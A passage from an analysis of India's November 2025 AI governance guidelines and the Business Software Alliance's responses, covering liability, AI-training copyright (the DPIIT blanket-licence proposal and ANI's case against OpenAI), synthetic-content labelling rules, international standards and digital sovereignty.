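BSA's third complaint was that the terms "peer monitoring" and "graded liability" were unclear, and it asked for further consultation to make them workable and "industry-aligned". The committee explains peer monitoring only by saying that "competitors and civil society observe and report violations". It does not say who receives the reports, what counts as violating a voluntary commitment or whether the accused company can reply. Competitors have a motive to accuse one another, and civil society groups can see little of the business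 software that BSA's members sell, because it runs inside other organisations.

The committee explains graded liability better, naming the factors that matter, but it does not weight them or define adequate due diligence. It evidently regarded this work as unfinished, because it put "clear liability regimes" on its short-term list. BSA welcomed proportional obligations, so its complaint was about the missing details, not the principle.

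### Implementation in 2026

The drafting committee's only indication of timing for the accountability measures was that MeitY "may publish a schedule to ensure compliance" with them in the next 9 to 12 months, which would run from August to November 2026. This could mean that the schedule should appear within that time or that companies should comply by then. The word "may" did not oblige MeitY to publish a schedule, and it is unclear whether it did so.

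Setting up the AIGG and the TPEC was a short-term task with no set date. In January 2026 the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, whose head is meant to chair the AIGG, released a white paper on putting AI governance into practice. According to New Kerala, the office proposed an institutional mechanism for this and stressed that any policy instrument depends on effective implementation. The proposal does not establish whether either body had started work or who its members were.

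The action plan calls for groundwork on the incident database in the short term and an operating national system only in the medium term, so a database still unfinished in late 2026 would not be behind schedule. Until the database works, the evidence of harm in India on which the committee plans to base risk rules will have to come from other sources.

The committee also counted on parliamentary hearings, where members could question companies about their voluntary promises. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology has held an inquiry into AI, titled *Impact of emergence of Artificial Technology and related issues*. MeitY officials gave evidence to it on 9 January 2025, three days after the date of the subcommittee's report, which was too early to examine how companies had responded to the final guidelines.

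## Copyright, content labelling and international standards

Some of BSA's requests were outside the drafting committee's authority. The industry department was already studying copyright, MeitY was writing binding rules on labels for AI-made content, and India's standards bureau had been adopting international AI standards. The committee mostly commented on this work and left the decisions to others.

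### Why fair dealing may not cover AI training

Training a language model involves copying text, because the developer collects and stores it. Copyright owners control copying, so the developer needs either their permission or an exception. In India the most likely exception is Section 52(1)(a) of the Copyright Act, which allows fair dealing for a short list of purposes, one of which is "private or personal use, including research".

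Under Indian law, a use that seems fair but is not on the list of exceptions gets no protection. American "fair use" has no closed list, so a US court can weigh a new kind of copying on its merits. Copying millions of articles to build a product for sale does not fit easily under India's exception for "private or personal use". MeitY's drafting committee read the exception as limited to non-commercial use and excluding research by organisations, and concluded that it might not cover much of modern AI training.

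A text and data mining (TDM) exception would remove the doubt. In *India's AI Moment*, Krishnamoorthy counted the guidelines as agreeing with BSA on this point, but he overstated what the committee wrote. It said that a separate committee under the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) "may consider a balanced approach" that enables TDM and protects copyright holders, and that it was waiting for the DPIIT committee's detailed recommendations. Elsewhere it said that copyright law "may need to be amended" to enable large-scale training. This goes further than the January report, but it is only a suggestion to the DPIIT committee.

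The suggestion also came late. DPIIT formed its committee on 28 April 2025. DPIIT's *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* (2025) shows that by 17 August Nasscom, the main association of India's technology industry, was dissenting from an approach that the other members supported. Most of the committee had probably decided against a TDM exception before MeitY published the guidelines in November.

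### BSA's letter and the DPIIT committee's answer

BSA wrote to the DPIIT committee on 16 July 2025, asking for a copyright exception for text and data mining (TDM) and advising against relying too heavily on licensing. It supported protection for artists against unauthorised digital replicas, work on technical signals that would let owners state their preferences about AI training, and strong remedies when a model's output infringes copyright. Under these proposals, a newspaper would have a claim if a chatbot reproduced its article, but could not claim payment merely because the article helped train the chatbot.

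The DPIIT committee rejected this. It released its paper on 8 December 2025, with 30 days for comments, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. The majority proposed a mandatory blanket licence. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not withhold their works, but developers would have to pay. A non-profit body formed by rights holders would collect a percentage of the revenue from AI systems trained on such works. Its member societies would distribute the money, including to non-members who had registered their works. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, which courts could review.

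| Model | Can the owner refuse? | Does the owner get paid for training? | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDM exception | No | No | Most technology companies consulted |
| TDM exception with opt-out | Yes, by taking action | Only through a separate deal | Nasscom and a few technology companies |
| Voluntary licensing | Yes | Yes, at a negotiated price | All content companies consulted |
| Mandatory blanket licence | No | Yes, at a fixed rate | Majority of the DPIIT committee |

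Rights holders argue that a plain exception takes away their power to bargain. DPIIT's committee agreed that such an exception would leave creators unable to seek compensation. The committee also doubted that an opt-out would help small creators, who may not know about it and cannot check whether developers respect it. Once somebody has copied a work and stripped out its metadata, the copy no longer carries the owner's opt-out. The committee thought an opt-out would be largely ineffective unless developers disclosed their training data in full, but it was reluctant to impose that burden on them.

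Nasscom's version of the copyright exception would have applied only to lawfully accessed works and only at the training stage, with a machine-readable opt-out for works on the open web and contract terms for works behind a paywall. BSA's position was fairly close to Nasscom's because it supported preference signals, though it is unclear whether BSA wanted those signals to bind developers.

The committee also declined to widen fair dealing. According to Mondaq's *Exploring the DPIIT's Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, the committee reasoned that fair dealing cannot give developers certainty in advance because it is a defence that a court must assess case by case.

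The committee rejected both sides' preferred models, as the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) noted. BSA did not get the terms it wanted on price or licensing. But it had also asked for legal certainty and a lawful way to train models, and the blanket licence would provide both without negotiations with individual publishers. The content industry would receive royalties but lose the right to refuse the use of its work, and that right may matter more than the money to a film studio or newspaper with its own AI plans.

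BSA repeated its request for the exception in the adoption agenda it prepared for the February 2026 AI Impact Summit, where it also asked for the removal of restrictions on moving data across borders.

### The Delhi High Court and the position in late 2026

The news agency Asian News International (ANI) sued OpenAI, a BSA member, in 2024 for using its articles to train and run ChatGPT. On 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop this use while the case continues. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that Bansal took the provisional view that this training falls within Section 52(1)(a) and does not infringe. Bansal also thought that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from many sources.

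Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call this interim order the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model on copyrighted works is infringement. The order contradicts MeitY's narrower reading of the same section. If it stands, the court will have given OpenAI much of what BSA wanted from Parliament, without requiring it to pay. Other developers would gain less, because the ruling is provisional and rests on the facts of ANI's case. A Hindustan Times opinion piece, *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026), warned developers not to misread the order as permission to ignore copyright.

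ANI has appealed. It argues that the judge stretched "private or personal use" to cover large-scale commercial exploitation, which Parliament never allowed. *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT* (Srivastava, 2026) sets out two further arguments. OpenAI has pleaded that ANI's content is a tiny fraction of its training data, so it is hard to see how losing that content would harm AI development. OpenAI also buys licences from publishers such as the Financial Times, and ANI asks what those licences are for if training is fair dealing. OpenAI might reply that it pays for access to archives, for the right to display articles, or to avoid lawsuits. Still, the licences show that at least some publishers can sell this use of their work, which makes it harder to argue that licensing is impractical.

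The appeal judges set the next hearing for 5 December 2026, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). OpenAI is also contesting part of the July ruling. In a filing of 21 November, it asked the court to rule that Indian copyright law cannot cover training done abroad, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026). Such a ruling could leave Indian start-ups that train their models in India more exposed to copyright claims than their foreign competitors.

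The blanket licence remains a proposal. The DPIIT committee had promised a second paper by February 2026 on who owns AI-generated works and who is liable when they infringe, but in October it had still not prepared one, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). India has three official positions on AI training: MeitY's committee leaned towards a TDM exception, DPIIT's committee rejected one in favour of royalties, and a judge has provisionally found that OpenAI needs neither.

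### Visible labels and hidden records

Viewers can read a visible label, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a video, but they need suitable software to see provenance metadata, which is stored inside the file. The best-known standard for this metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe and Microsoft, both BSA members, helped to found.

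Under C2PA, the program that creates an image attaches a cryptographically signed record of how and when it did so and whether it used AI. Editing programs can add their own entries. An app that supports the standard checks the signature and shows the viewer the record. If somebody has altered the image without recording the change, the check fails.

A forger can crop out or blur a visible label. Metadata holds more information, but someone watching a forwarded clip cannot see it if the app does not display it, and a screenshot does not preserve it. C2PA can therefore be combined with invisible watermarks and digital fingerprints, which help a service match a file that has lost its metadata to its record.

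MeitY's drafting committee discussed both watermarks and C2PA without choosing between them. It recommended a committee of experts from government, industry, academia and standards bodies "to develop global standards" on authentication and provenance, and asked the proposed AIGG to review Indian rules on the subject. It also noted that malicious users can bypass such tools and that tracing content can threaten privacy. BSA wanted India to endorse an existing standard, and the expert committee might write a different one, though BSA could fairly welcome the emphasis on global standards.

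By then MeitY was also working on a stricter approach. In October 2025 it had published draft amendments to the IT Rules, which online intermediaries must follow to keep their immunity for users' content. The draft would have required labels on "synthetically generated information", covering at least a tenth of an image or the first tenth of an audio clip. BSA filed its objections on 4 November, the day before the guidelines came out.

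BSA objected mainly to the visible label. The draft appeared to let companies choose between a label and embedded metadata, but it required them to display either one visibly, which defeats the purpose of metadata. BSA argued that labels are easy to remove, spoil people's enjoyment of a work and put Indian content at a disadvantage against content from countries without such a rule. It wanted MeitY to accept any suitable machine-readable method and to name C2PA as one way to comply. BSA is right that labels are easy to remove, but so is metadata, and this could equally be a reason to require both.

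BSA also said the draft's definition was too broad because it would cover cropping, noise reduction, video compression and text summaries. It asked MeitY to limit the definition to content intended or likely to mislead or cause harm. BSA accepted that platforms should not remove provenance records, but wanted MeitY to drop a ban on "enabling" their removal, since a developer cannot control what its customers' customers do.

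BSA's request to exclude everything generated within enterprise business environments was harder to justify. An advertising agency can use business software to make a film star appear to endorse a product. The public will see the result even though the software company deals only with the agency.

MeitY notified the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They cover audio and visual material that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. They exclude routine good-faith editing and the ordinary preparation of documents and presentations, as long as the result is not a false record. Services that let people create synthetic content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical measures to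 check the answer, and label the content where appropriate.

MeitY narrowed the definition and dropped the one-tenth rule. The exclusion for ordinary documents also covers much of what BSA members' software produces, though it falls short of the exemption for business software that BSA wanted. These changes match BSA's objections, but other companies had similar reasons to object to the draft. BSA had also asked for a choice of labelling methods, but the rules require a visible label and, where feasible, metadata too. They also keep the ban on enabling their removal. The guidelines take a voluntary approach to provenance, but the same ministry now imposes a legal duty, and an intermediary that ignores it risks losing its immunity.

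### International standards and an Indian risk framework

BSA's older requests for compatible standards had a better outcome, although there is little sign that BSA caused it. MeitY lists 26 AI and data standards that the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) has published and five more under development. All 26 are Indian editions of documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. BIS also takes part in the international committee that writes such standards.

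One of the 26 is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation. A company that adopts it must set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks, check whether its controls work and fix any that don't. An outside auditor can certify that the company meets the standard. The company can use the same management system in Pune and Munich, which is the kind of interoperability BSA has asked for. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, but does not show that a particular hiring tool is fair or meets a particular country's law.

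Other parts of the guidelines follow international models. BSA advised the telecom regulator in 2022 to reuse OECD definitions, and the guidelines' glossary uses the OECD's definition of an AI system word for word. The committee cites the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, but only as an example of a voluntary commitment. India is not a member of the G7, and the committee does not ask companies to sign the code.

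At the same time, the committee wants an India-specific framework for assessing and classifying risk, based on evidence of local harm and on the country's social, economic and cultural conditions. This is sound, because a bias test designed in Europe is unlikely to cover caste discrimination, and a chatbot that is safe in English may give dangerous advice in Bhojpuri. The committee also singles out deepfakes that target women and recommendation systems that exploit children. Its broad risk categories, which include malicious use, discrimination and loss of control, would be familiar to regulators elsewhere.

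Whether such a framework conflicts with interoperability depends on what it requires of companies. Suppose a firm sells credit-scoring software in both India and the EU, where the AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk. India's own classification would not conflict with interoperability here. If India also rates the software high-risk and requires a check for caste bias, the firm can add one test to its existing process and record the result in the same file. If India gives it a lower rating, the firm can follow the EU standard in both places.

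If India refuses to accept work done for other regulators, the firm might have to repeat its security tests in an Indian laboratory, rewrite its documentation in a different format or obtain a second certificate for the same controls. That would raise costs without necessarily making borrowers safer. It would also hurt Indian companies trying to sell abroad if other countries responded in kind. A direct conflict between countries' rules would be rarer, but could arise if India required the firm to test with personal data that another country's law forbade it to collect or transfer.

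The guidelines don't say whether Indian regulators would accept foreign tests and certificates. There is some reason for optimism, because the committee asks BIS to develop standards on AI risk categories and certification, and BIS has so far relied on international texts. But the telecom department's engineering centre has written its own voluntary standard for assessing fairness, so India will not always adopt international standards. An Indian framework could still meet BSA's earlier condition that national standards be compatible with international ones.

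### Digital sovereignty

By 2026 BSA was more concerned about local content requirements, under which a company can meet every technical standard and still lose a government contract because its product is not Indian enough. That October, BSA's Krishnamoorthy and Young (2026) urged India in *AI, Sovereignty, and Security* to modernise public procurement and put access to the best technology ahead of "misplaced local content requirements". They based sovereignty on capability, collaboration, resilience and trust, and said it depends on being able to govern, operate and rely on critical systems securely. BSA had also published a paper on India's digital sovereignty.

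This definition suits BSA's members, many of them American, because a foreign company can meet it by supplying a secure system. It also has merit, since a locally made product with poor security does little for a country's independence. But it gives less weight to the risk that a foreign supplier could withdraw even a secure service under pressure from its own government.

The November 2025 guidelines support both sides of this argument. In the foreword, MeitY secretary S. Krishnan lists "technological self-reliance" among the aims of the government's AI programme. The programme was then supporting four start-ups to build sovereign Indian models and offering subsidised access to more than 38,000 processors. Such subsidies help Indian developers without shutting out foreign ones, whereas a local content rule would exclude some foreign developers even if there were an agreement on technical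 standards.
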